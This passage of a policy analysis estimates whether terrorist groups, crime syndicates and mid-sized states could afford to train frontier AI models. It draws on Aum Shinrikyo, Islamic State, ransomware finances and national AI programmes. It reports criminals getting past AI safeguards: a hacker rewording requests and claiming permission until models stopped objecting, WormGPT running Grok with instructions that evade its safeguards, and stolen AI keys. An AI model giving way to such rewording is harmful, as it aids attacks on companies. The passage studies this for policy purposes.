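Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Full-time members gave it everything they owned, and new followers could pay thousands of dollars to drink some of Asahara's blood. Aum spent about $7 million on a failed election campaign in 1990 and could still pay for its weapons. Estimates of its total wealth run as high as $1 billion, but they are rough and include land and buildings.

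Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists. Hideo Murai, who directed the technical work, had studied astrophysics and done research at a steel company. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

Endo led the biological work, which failed completely. In 1990 he tried to make botulinum toxin in huge homemade tanks. Aum may have produced 450 tons of liquid, which members sprayed from trucks near the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank and nearly drowned. In 1993 Endo tried anthrax, but Aum released a harmless vaccine strain, and its homemade sprayer kept breaking down. Both times, Aum began mass production without confirming that its material was dangerous.

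The chemical work went better. In the summer of 1993, Tsuchiya made 10–20 grams of the nerve agent sarin about a month after setting up his equipment. Murai then asked for 70 tons. Aum built a factory called Satyan 7 near Mount Fuji, where about 100 members worked. The United Nations later estimated the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million.

Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the sarin plant case from November 1993 to late December 1994, and the factory produced no sarin in that time. Its managers had tried to scale up Tsuchiya's laboratory process without knowing how to run a chemical plant. Hurried welding caused leaks, a reactor overflowed, and only three of the five production stages worked properly. Aum tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer who had experience making sarin.

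All the sarin that Aum used therefore came from its laboratories. In June 1994 the group released some in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The following January, newspapers reported chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the leaders ordered the destruction of their stock. In March they learned that the police were about to raid them. Members hurriedly made a new batch, which was only about 35% pure, and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured perhaps several hundred. A purer batch or a better way of spreading it could have killed many more.

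Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to secrecy. Aum chose its scientists from the few members it trusted, whereas a normal laboratory can advertise for the best person. It put Endo, who had trained on viruses, in charge of growing bacteria, and he kept the job through repeated failures because he ranked high in the sect. Tsuchiya, the better scientist, ranked low and had to use a production method he thought was worse. No outside expert could examine what had gone wrong, so Endo could keep blaming the sprayer. Police investigations were slow and weak, but fear of them twice made Aum dismantle its work.

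Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, likewise stresses that Aum's biological work failed despite the group's impressive resources and dedicated people. But Aum persisted and learned. After its first sarin truck caught fire during an attack, Aum built a better one within months. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues take the failures as a warning that a patient group may eventually succeed.

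The difference between the two programmes also matters for AI. At the report's launch, Danzig said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Fine-tuning a downloaded model is closer to following a recipe, but training a frontier model requires the judgement that Endo lacked. It also requires scaling up a process that works at small scale, which is where Satyan 7 failed.

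Training an AI model is in some ways easier than what Aum attempted. Developers can see from test scores within hours whether a model is improving, while Aum never knew what its bacteria could do. Training a model is also legal, so a group that nobody suspects could hire people and buy equipment openly. But Aum couldn't make Satyan 7 work, and that plant cost less than a twentieth of the follower's budget for one year.

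### What Islamic State built

Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. It controlled cities, factories and a university in Mosul, and no police force was going to raid it.

The Islamic State's greatest technical success was making ordinary weapons. Conflict Armament Research, which traces arms, visited the group's workshops around Mosul in late 2016 and found that they had made rockets and mortar rounds in large numbers, to standard designs and with quality checks. The workshops relied on chemicals and other supplies bought in bulk, largely in Turkey. From 2016 the group also modified shop-bought drones to drop small bombs on Iraqi troops, who had never faced a similar threat.

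Islamic State's chemical weapons injured and frightened people but killed few, far fewer than its guns and car bombs did. The group used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and made a crude form of sulphur mustard. It had a specialist, Abu Malik, who had worked on chemical weapons for Saddam Hussein's government. An American airstrike killed him in January 2015, and later strikes and arrests further damaged the programme.

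Other groups have also done best with things that somebody else designed. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap Swiss timer that reminded drivers when their parking ran out. Such work needs ingenuity and a supply of parts, and a group can easily try again after a failure. Terrorist groups have done far worse at research that takes years and depends on many specialists and precise equipment, because an arrest, an airstrike or a leader's whim can end it at any time. Training a frontier model would be research of that kind, and it would also need a 30-megawatt building, which a group in Islamic State's position could hardly have protected from airstrikes.

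As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues say terrorists need days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. Training a model to match K3 would take about 19 months even with 20,000 chips and an experienced team, which is closest to the nuclear timescale.

### A rich sect, or a group with a state behind it

A group could avoid most of these problems if it looked harmless. A modern sect with Aum's wealth, several thousand graduates among its members and no criminal record could set up an AI company, rent chips under its own name and hire engineers who knew nothing of its plans. Aum used front companies to buy chemicals, and its status as a religious organization gave it some protection from the authorities.

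Such a sect might pass the second check until someone became suspicious, but it would still have trouble with the first. If Aum really had $1 billion, including property, the follower's budget would have used up most of it in a year, though it could have afforded a project at the bottom of the range. The sect would also need leaders who let good researchers overrule them, and Aum's leaders did the opposite. No known terrorist group has met all these conditions, but one could, and people might not recognize it as a terrorist group until it attacked. Until then, it would have much the same opportunities as a private company.

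Danzig and colleagues treat state sponsorship as the exception to their argument about secrecy, because governments can recruit far more widely. But a sponsor would have little reason to help a group train its own model. If it had a good model, it could give the group a copy or do the work for it, and without one its help would be less useful. Iran, Hezbollah's sponsor, has the money but is under an American arms embargo and needs a way around the controls on advanced chips. A sponsored group's access to AI therefore depends mainly on what its sponsor can build, buy or steal.

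### How terrorists use AI now

Terrorist groups already use AI, but the known cases involve models that other people trained. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve its security. AI also helped it learn to arm drones. One former commander, who valued AI for its accuracy, said that "trial and error can kill you." The same article says the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

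In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people. The engineer of the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind it researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism has counted about 30 plots and attacks in which the perpetrators got practical help from AI, with more than 70 deaths in total.

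These cases don't show how many people would have died without AI. The Boko Haram accounts come from memory, and the Delhi engineer might have managed with YouTube alone. Sceptics argue that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities, and that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Small gains may matter most to scattered groups. Broekaret and Clarke point out that tools that make attacks easier to plan are especially useful to movements as decentralized as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) think the jihadist movement is too fractured to carry out another operation as sophisticated as the September 2001 attacks.

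The tools named in these cases, ChatGPT and Claude Code, are online services whose developers withhold the weights. Terrorists could still use them because anyone can open an account. The obstacle was the services' own safeguards, which are uneven. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had put nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models and that about a third of the answers would have helped an attacker. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for attacks. Neither test shows that a real group could have carried out the plans.

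Sceptics say terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and reliable. A downloaded model with its safeguards removed is all of these and also private, so that preference is a reason to expect terrorists to use open models more. There is little sign of this yet. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported on more than 130 models and found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This is hard to reconcile with Tech Against Terrorism's own count of 30 cases, unless it was referring only to altered open models. Groups that run models privately would also leave little evidence.

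### The Belfer Center's predictions

Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) ends with nine predictions about how such an attack might happen. A major event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained the reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects the first major event to be a cyber, chemical or biological attack using either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. He expects credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

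All the routes he describes start from an existing model, and he estimates that altering an open one costs a few thousand dollars at most. Assuming open models lag by about six months, he expected one to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

Similar forecasts have been wrong before. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures predicted after Aum's attacks that there would be a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Casper's prediction is easier to fulfil, because it includes cyberattacks and sets a fairly low threshold. Aum's subway attack would have met that threshold, but the Delhi bombing would probably have been too small.

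### The verdict for terrorist groups

Cost would constrain any known terrorist group that tried to train a frontier model itself. Al-Shabaab and what remains of Islamic State's leadership have far too little money. Hezbollah comes closer and might have enough within two years. But it would still have to obtain thousands of chips despite sanctions, recruit an experienced team and protect the site from Israel. Two years looks far too short for the whole project.

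If one developer withholds its weights, a terrorist group's access to the capability is delayed by four to seven months, until a similar open model is available, though the length of the delay is less certain for biological weapons. Running the model would not be much of an obstacle, since a tenth of al-Shabaab's yearly income would rent the servers for K3 for almost 18 years. A small cell with only a gaming computer might have to wait about a year. Withholding the weights does not limit whatever help a group can get from an online service despite its safeguards.

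If every developer able to build a frontier model withheld the weights, a group without a state sponsor would have to steal them, rely on older open models and online services, or train a model itself. Few such groups could steal the weights without an insider's help. Withholding would therefore limit the unfiltered use of new models by nearly all of them.

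## Criminal organizations

Criminal organizations are businesses, and a few of them take in many times the close follower's $700 million a year, whereas a terrorist group would have to pay for a model out of its reserves. Criminal organizations buy tools that they expect to pay for themselves, so whether one would train a model depends on what it could get more cheaply elsewhere.

### What criminals earn

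Hackers have the most obvious use for a capable model. Ransomware gangs break into an organization's computers, steal or encrypt its files and demand a ransom, usually in cryptocurrency. The payments appear on public ledgers, so the analysis firm Chainalysis can add them up. It counted $820 million for 2025, 8% less than for 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026). Its highest annual total was about $1.25 billion, for 2023.

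These totals usually grow as investigators identify more payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* (2026) reports that Chainalysis raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million, and the 2025 total may still pass $900 million. Marrinan's *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (2026) adds that firms like Chainalysis report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so the true figures are probably higher.

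About 85 groups now compete for this money, which averages out to less than $10 million each. Only 29% of victims paid in 2025, down from 79% in 2022, but the gangs are still active. They claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Bitdefender in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

The largest gangs earn far more than the average gang. According to Chainalysis, Conti took in $180 million in 2021. American prosecutors said in 2024 that LockBit had extorted at least $500 million since 2019, or a little over $100 million a year. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that North Korea's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but they work for a state.

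Online fraud is a much bigger business. In Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, syndicates run guarded compounds where thousands of workers, many of them held by force, talk strangers into fake investments and romances. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that these syndicates stole $43.8 billion a year. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how many people work in the compounds or how much each one brings in.

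Individual fortunes can also be very large. In October 2025, American prosecutors moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, whom they accused of running such compounds. The company denied the accusation. The bitcoin would pay for the follower's programme for 21 years.

Estimates for drug cartels are older and vary more. In 2010, RAND researchers estimated that Mexican traffickers earned about $6.6 billion a year from exporting drugs to the United States, while American officials cited $19–29 billion.

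| Group or trade | Yearly income | Multiple of the close follower's $700 million |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, average for 2019–2024 | About $100 million | 0.15 |
| Conti, 2021 | $180 million | 0.26 |
| All ransomware gangs, 2025 | $820 million | 1.2 |
| Mexican drug exporters, 2010 | $6.6 billion or more | 9 |
| Scam syndicates in three countries, 2023 | About $44 billion | 63 |

These figures are revenues, and profits are lower, but a big scam syndicate or cartel could still pay for a follower's programme on its own. Moving the money wouldn't be a great obstacle. Chinese-language laundering networks alone handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

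Most criminals with this much money don't need a frontier model. In February 2026, the British institute AISI reported on tests of 14 models on long tasks that imitate real crimes. Text-based models gave little practical help with fraud, although "uncensored" open models were riskier than guarded closed ones, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). Scammers use chatbots to write and translate messages, but an ordinary model is good enough for that. Cartels mainly grow, make and move drugs. Ransomware gangs would gain more from a better model but have much less money to spend on one.

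### Conti's payroll

Conti is the best-documented ransomware gang. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of its internal messages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) matched Bitcoin addresses in the messages to public payment records and traced $77.9 million of income and $31.2 million of expenses, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. The messages cover about 20 months, so the expenses come to about $19 million a year, less than 3% of the follower's budget.

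Conti licensed its software to affiliates, freelance hackers who carried out attacks and kept most of the ransom. Conti's share was most often 20%. At that rate, it would have kept only $16 million of the ransoms that Gray and colleagues traced, about half of what it spent. It must have had income that they couldn't see, and they also found money left over from Ryuk, an earlier ransomware operation. A fifth of Chainalysis's $180 million would be $36 million. Even one of the biggest gangs of its day may therefore have had only tens of millions of dollars a year to spend.

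One Conti manager's team had 81 people and cost $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 per person. That's roughly $22,000 a year, a fifteenth of the $330,000 assumed earlier for an AI developer. The gang's best-paid member received at least $1.2 million in the traced payments and the second-best-paid $470,000, so Conti could have afforded a few expensive experts, but it couldn't have paid 300 people at those rates.

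Conti recruited openly, advertising for programmers, system administrators and web designers on ordinary Russian job sites, though its managers misled some of the people they hired. Workers asked why they had to take their pay in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer. The journalist Brian Krebs, who read Conti's messages, described frequent burnout and turnover among the low-paid staff. A gang can tolerate that turnover when the work is testing malware against antivirus programs, but a training project would suffer more if it lost the one person who understood why a run was failing.

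Large staffs also leak. In August 2021, six months before the big leak, an unhappy affiliate published Conti's training manuals. If each of 300 employees independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the project, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be 45%, compared with 1% for a team of five.

Exposure doesn't always lead to arrest. The United States offered $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in 2023 it joined Britain in sanctioning seven people from the closely connected Trickbot group. Russia has usually left such gangs alone when they attack foreigners. But Russia is under an American arms embargo, so the chip rules of November 2026 apply to companies based there. A Russian gang would probably have to rent its cluster abroad, where the police could seize the equipment and question the staff.

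### Why criminals usually buy

Companies face a similar choice when they need something new: they can make it themselves or buy it from an existing supplier. Making it gives them control and perhaps an advantage over competitors, but buying is usually cheaper because the supplier spreads its costs over many customers.

Ransomware gangs already buy many of their tools and services. Affiliates rent the malware in exchange for a share of each ransom. Leaked LockBit records described in *Inside LockBit* (2025) include invitations to an entry-level affiliate programme that cost $777 to join. Initial access brokers sell ways into networks they have already breached. Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. A model that replaced every broker would therefore save ransomware gangs a combined total of about $14 million a year.

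Criminals do have one reason to make things themselves, since they can't sue a supplier who cheats them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude. It secretly passed its customers' questions to a different model and also stole their passwords. A downloaded open-weight model largely avoids this problem, because the user doesn't depend on a supplier.

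### A gang with $100 million a year

A gang with $100 million a year left after paying its affiliates would have nearly three times what Conti was estimated to have in 2021. If it spent half of that on a model, the price of matching Kimi K3 would have to fall fourteenfold to fit its budget. That would take 14 months if the price fell tenfold a year and 29 months if it fell threefold. Carrying out the project might add a year. The gang would therefore need two to three and a half years to get a model comparable to Kimi K3, which it can already download.

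| Option | Cost | Time until usable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model like Kimi K3 | $700 million (range $200 million to $1.8 billion) at today's prices | More than two years | A large staff and a cluster that investigators could find |
| Running Kimi K3 on two rented servers | $560,000 a year | Days | The hosting company could identify the customer |
| Running it with extra training | $3–12 million in the first year | Months | A small team could talk |
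| Using a closed model through stolen or false accounts | Often very little | Hours or days | The developer sees the traffic and can close the account |

The third row includes $1–10 million for computing, which Wallace and colleagues assumed for a well-equipped attacker, and $1.65 million for five engineers at Western pay. This option would pay for itself if it raised the gang's income by 3–12%, while running the plain model would do so with an increase of less than 1%.

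The gang's own model would have to do far better. Suppose, generously, that it were better than any published model and that open models took six months to catch up. To recover $700 million in that time, the gang would have to earn at a rate of $1.4 billion a year from the model alone, while all ransomware gangs together took $820 million in 2025. Even if the model cost $200 million, the bottom of the price range, recovering that in six months would require four times the gang's usual rate of income. If the project had an even chance of failing, the required earnings would double.

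The gang might recover its spending by selling the flaws its model finds. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised payments of up to $20 million for a complete method of breaking into a phone. To recover $700 million, the gang would need to sell 35 of these methods at the top price before rivals with open models found the same flaws or manufacturers fixed them.

A syndicate with billions of dollars could ignore some of these calculations. If it also owned real companies, it could rent chips and hire engineers under their names, at least until the authorities began to investigate. It would still have to spend $700 million to train a model that it could otherwise get for free.

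### From WormGPT to stolen keys

Sellers of criminal AI tools have faced the same choice since 2023, and in the known cases they reused other people's models. In July 2023, the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malware and fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was built on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. Criminals preferred to download even a model this small. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $34,000 today at the chip speed and rent used for the Kimi K2 example.

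| Tool | Appeared | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J, an open-weight model, according to the seller |
| Two later tools under the WormGPT name | 2024–2025 | Mixtral, an open-weight model, and xAI's Grok, reached through its online service |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | Commercial services, including Google's Gemini, despite the seller's claims |
| Agent frameworks and pooled accounts | 2026 | Whatever model the user connects |

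WormGPT's seller withdrew it within weeks of the publicity, but others took over the name. In 2025, the security firm Cato Networks extracted the instructions from two later versions and found that one ran on Mixtral and the other on Grok. The Grok version used a closed model with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

In February 2026, Google reported that the seller of Xanthorox, an AI hacking tool, relied on commercial AI products. This contradicted *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which cites Xanthorox as a model purpose-built for hacking and designed to run on private infrastructure.

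Criminals still buy ready-made tools. Google has reported underground markets for AI tools that help with phishing, malware and research into software flaws. Sales of such tools could hardly fund a training programme. Another product, WormGPT 4, sold for $50 a month in 2025. At that price, it would take more than a million subscribers to pay for one year of the follower's programme.

By 2026, attackers no longer needed a special chatbot, because free frameworks such as PentAGI could direct a general-purpose model through the steps of an attack, from finding targets to stealing data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists other free programs that open accounts automatically, exploit free trials or pool many accounts. Some attackers avoid paying for the model by stealing the digital keys that companies use to connect their software to an AI service.

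### Which models criminals use

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a September commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. One might have expected criminals, like terrorists, to prefer open models for their privacy. The commentary cites OpenAI's July 2026 report on a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police.

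Anthropic's cases involve more technical skill. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code for large-scale data theft and extortion. A year later, it found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, using Claude in much the same way. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys programmers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

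During these break-ins, the hackers also stole victims' AI keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so the victim paid for the computing and appeared to be the source of the traffic.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

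This evidence is biased because Anthropic found the 832 accounts with its own automated safeguards and investigators, so all of them were using Claude. If a gang ran Kimi K3 on a rented server, no AI company would have a log of it. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose that AI companies catch one in ten criminals who use their services, while investigators identify one in 200 of those who use open models. If nine out of ten known cases then involved closed models, more than twice as many criminals would still be using open models as closed ones.

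Cases that come to light in other ways are more informative, but there are few of them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS learned about him from files on a computer he used for his attacks, rather than from an AI company. He too had used closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. They objected ten times in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past each objection by rewording his request.

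In another case, Google discovered that well-known cybercriminals were planning to attack many organizations at once through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a stolen password skip the second login step. The attackers' code contained long textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to write it. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini but can't say which one it was, and an open model could have left the same traces.

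Some criminal activity suggests a real preference for closed models. Criminals go to the trouble of stealing keys and running networks of false accounts, and Anthropic says multiple groups now steal AI access mainly to resell it. One Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. The gang probably would not have made this effort if it had been satisfied with open models.

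But stolen access also provides free computing, which is attractive whatever the quality of the model. Criminals could use open models without paying for computing too. Researchers quoted in Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* found that hackers could easily take over other people's computers that were already running them. The people who thought they were buying cheap Claude were getting a different model, and the sellers evidently expected them not to notice.

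Habit and timing probably explain part of the pattern too. Most of the documented attacks happened before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared in the summer of 2026. Uren thinks the hacker in Ethiopia could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own machine. The criminals in the cases Anthropic documented also did not use its strongest models. The company found no such misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. If developers protected their ordinary models equally well, more criminals would presumably switch to open models.

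Criminals probably did prefer closed models until mid-2026, because those models were better and their safeguards were easy to get around. The published cases probably make this preference look stronger than it was. Neither point gives a gang a reason to train its own model.

### If strong open models stopped appearing

The calculation depends on others continuing to publish good models. Washington has been debating restrictions on open models similar to those on chips, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Anthropic has proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, according to Mishcon de Reya (2026). Measures like these, or China's draft export rules, might slow or end the supply of open models.

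If developers withheld the weights of new models, criminals would still have the models they had already downloaded. They would lose little at first, because those models would remain good enough for much of their ordinary work. The loss would grow as companies used newer closed models to find and fix their own security weaknesses.

A gang that wanted a better model would first try to steal one. An organization with $100 million a year could offer an AI company employee $10 million for a copy of the weights, which is a twentieth of the lowest estimate for a follower's programme. The attempts to access the unreleased Claude model suggest that some gangs would try. Developers could therefore expect more bribery and blackmail if open releases ended.

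Training would also become a better investment, because a gang's own model would keep its advantage for longer. Spread over three years of use, a $700 million budget comes to $233 million a year, a sixth of the rate in the earlier example. But it would buy only a model like K3, which is already public. Matching the best closed models of late 2026 costs about $25 billion a year. A gang that could spend $50 million would wait 2.7 years to afford this if the price fell tenfold a year, or 5.7 years if it fell threefold. A syndicate that could spend $1 billion would wait 1.4 to 2.9 years. Each would then need perhaps another year to complete the project.

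When a single developer withholds its weights, criminals must wait about four to seven months to run a comparable model privately. In the meantime, many can use the closed model if they can get around its safeguards and keep finding new accounts. If every developer able to build a frontier model withheld the weights, even the richest syndicate would probably need more than two years to train an equivalent. This would significantly limit private use of the newest models by criminals who couldn't steal the weights.

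## Mid-sized states

Unlike a crime syndicate, a government can fund a model from taxes for decades without earning the money back, and it doesn't have to hide the project from its own police. Most states with a serious AI programme could find the close follower's $700 million a year if they wanted a model badly enough. They differ more in whether anyone may legally sell them advanced American chips. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, France, South Korea, Japan, India and the EU as a whole can buy them, in some cases with a license, while Russia, Iran and North Korea can't.

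### States that can buy chips

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They say a determined state can always build "last year's model", because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so quickly. But keeping up with the leaders takes spending that grows every year and experience that money alone doesn't buy.

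Much of their evidence comes from CNAS, the think tank that published the study of Aum Shinrikyo. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government-backed AI projects outside the two leading countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the count rose from one in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026.

Few of those countries are trying to build anything like Kimi K3. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and that totals elsewhere rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. Even these totals include announced plans as well as money already spent. CNAS concludes that "only a handful" of countries can develop competitive frontier models, which is a more cautious claim than Woodward and Rogoyski's.

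| State | Money | Leading home-built model |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon, up to 180 billion weights |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for HUMAIN, a state company | ALLaM, 34 billion weights |
| EU jointly | €200 billion target for public and private investment | EuroLLM, 22 billion weights |
| France | €3 billion raised by the company Mistral in September 2026 | Mistral Large 4, about 1 trillion weights |
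| South Korea | About $7 billion in the government's 2026 AI budget | A.X K1, 519 billion weights, and its successor K2 |
| Japan | A reported ¥1 trillion (about $6.5 billion) over five years for a national model | SoftBank's Sarashina, up to 460 billion weights |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, with an increase planned | Sarvam's largest model, 105 billion weights |

The UAE, Saudi and EU figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski. They are far larger than $700 million a year, but most of the money goes to data centers, chips and shares in other companies. The EU intends to help build four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, five times as many as in the cluster Moonshot reportedly used for K3. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium the EU funds to train open models in European languages, has a budget of only €37 million.

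Chips are no longer scarce for the richest of these states. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. A month earlier, Nvidia had promised more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. These deliveries require American approval. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American technology, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China without that technology.

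Experienced people are harder to get. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, more than Mistral used for Large 4, though they are an older generation and many researchers share them. Nobody has yet trained a comparable model on it. It is also hard to keep going, as the UAE's record shows. In 2023 one of its state institutes trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. By the usual rule, that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Moonshot needed to pretrain Kimi K2 two years later. Falcon-180B was the largest open-weight model at the time, but the institute's later models have been much smaller.

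South Korea has been the strictest about independence. Its government runs a contest in which companies compete for public support, and it wants the models trained from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's entry used a component with Alibaba's weights. SK Telecom, another contestant, trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, according to CNAS. With 33 billion active weights and about 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or a nineteenth of the estimate for K3. SK Telecom clearly knows how to train a large model, but so far it has used relatively little compute.

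### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, provided the best counterexample to Woodward and Rogoyski a few weeks after they wrote, when it released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It had trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*.

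That is 5.8 million chip-hours. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier for this generation of chips, the run cost about $23 million. At 25% utilization, the chips would have performed roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the estimate for K3. Running the same chips all year, including for experiments, would cost $140 million. If staff and data account for a fifth of the total budget, that budget is $175 million a year, just below the close follower's range. The true figure may be higher, because Mistral continued reinforcement learning after the preview and may have used other machines.

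So an experienced team working in the open can apparently get close to K3 for far less than $700 million a year. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Artificial Analysis gave the Large 4 preview 38 points on its index and ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China. K3 has 44 points, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about the same size as Large 4, has 46. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 53, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*.

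Those scores give a rough minimum for how many months Large 4 was behind the frontier. K3 came out in July, almost three months before the Large 4 preview, and was the stronger model. Open models like K3 have trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so Large 4 was at least seven to ten months behind, and perhaps a year or more. Every other state in the table is further behind on that index.

Large 4 does better in some fields. It scored 16% on a test of legal work, compared with 5% for GPT-6 Astra, but 23% on a test of using a computer's command line, compared with 60% for Astra. Mistral also claims the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws from start to finish. Astra scored 0% on that test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, presumably because they refused the tasks, so the ranking may not reflect ability. On another security test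 in the same set, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%.

Whether this refutes Woodward and Rogoyski depends on what "independent" means. Mistral trained independently in the sense used for the cost estimates here, since it needed nobody else's weights and says it relied on distillation much less than its competitors did. But Woodward and Rogoyski mean independence from foreign suppliers as well, and Mistral's chips are American. Large 4 also fits their remark about last year's model almost exactly.

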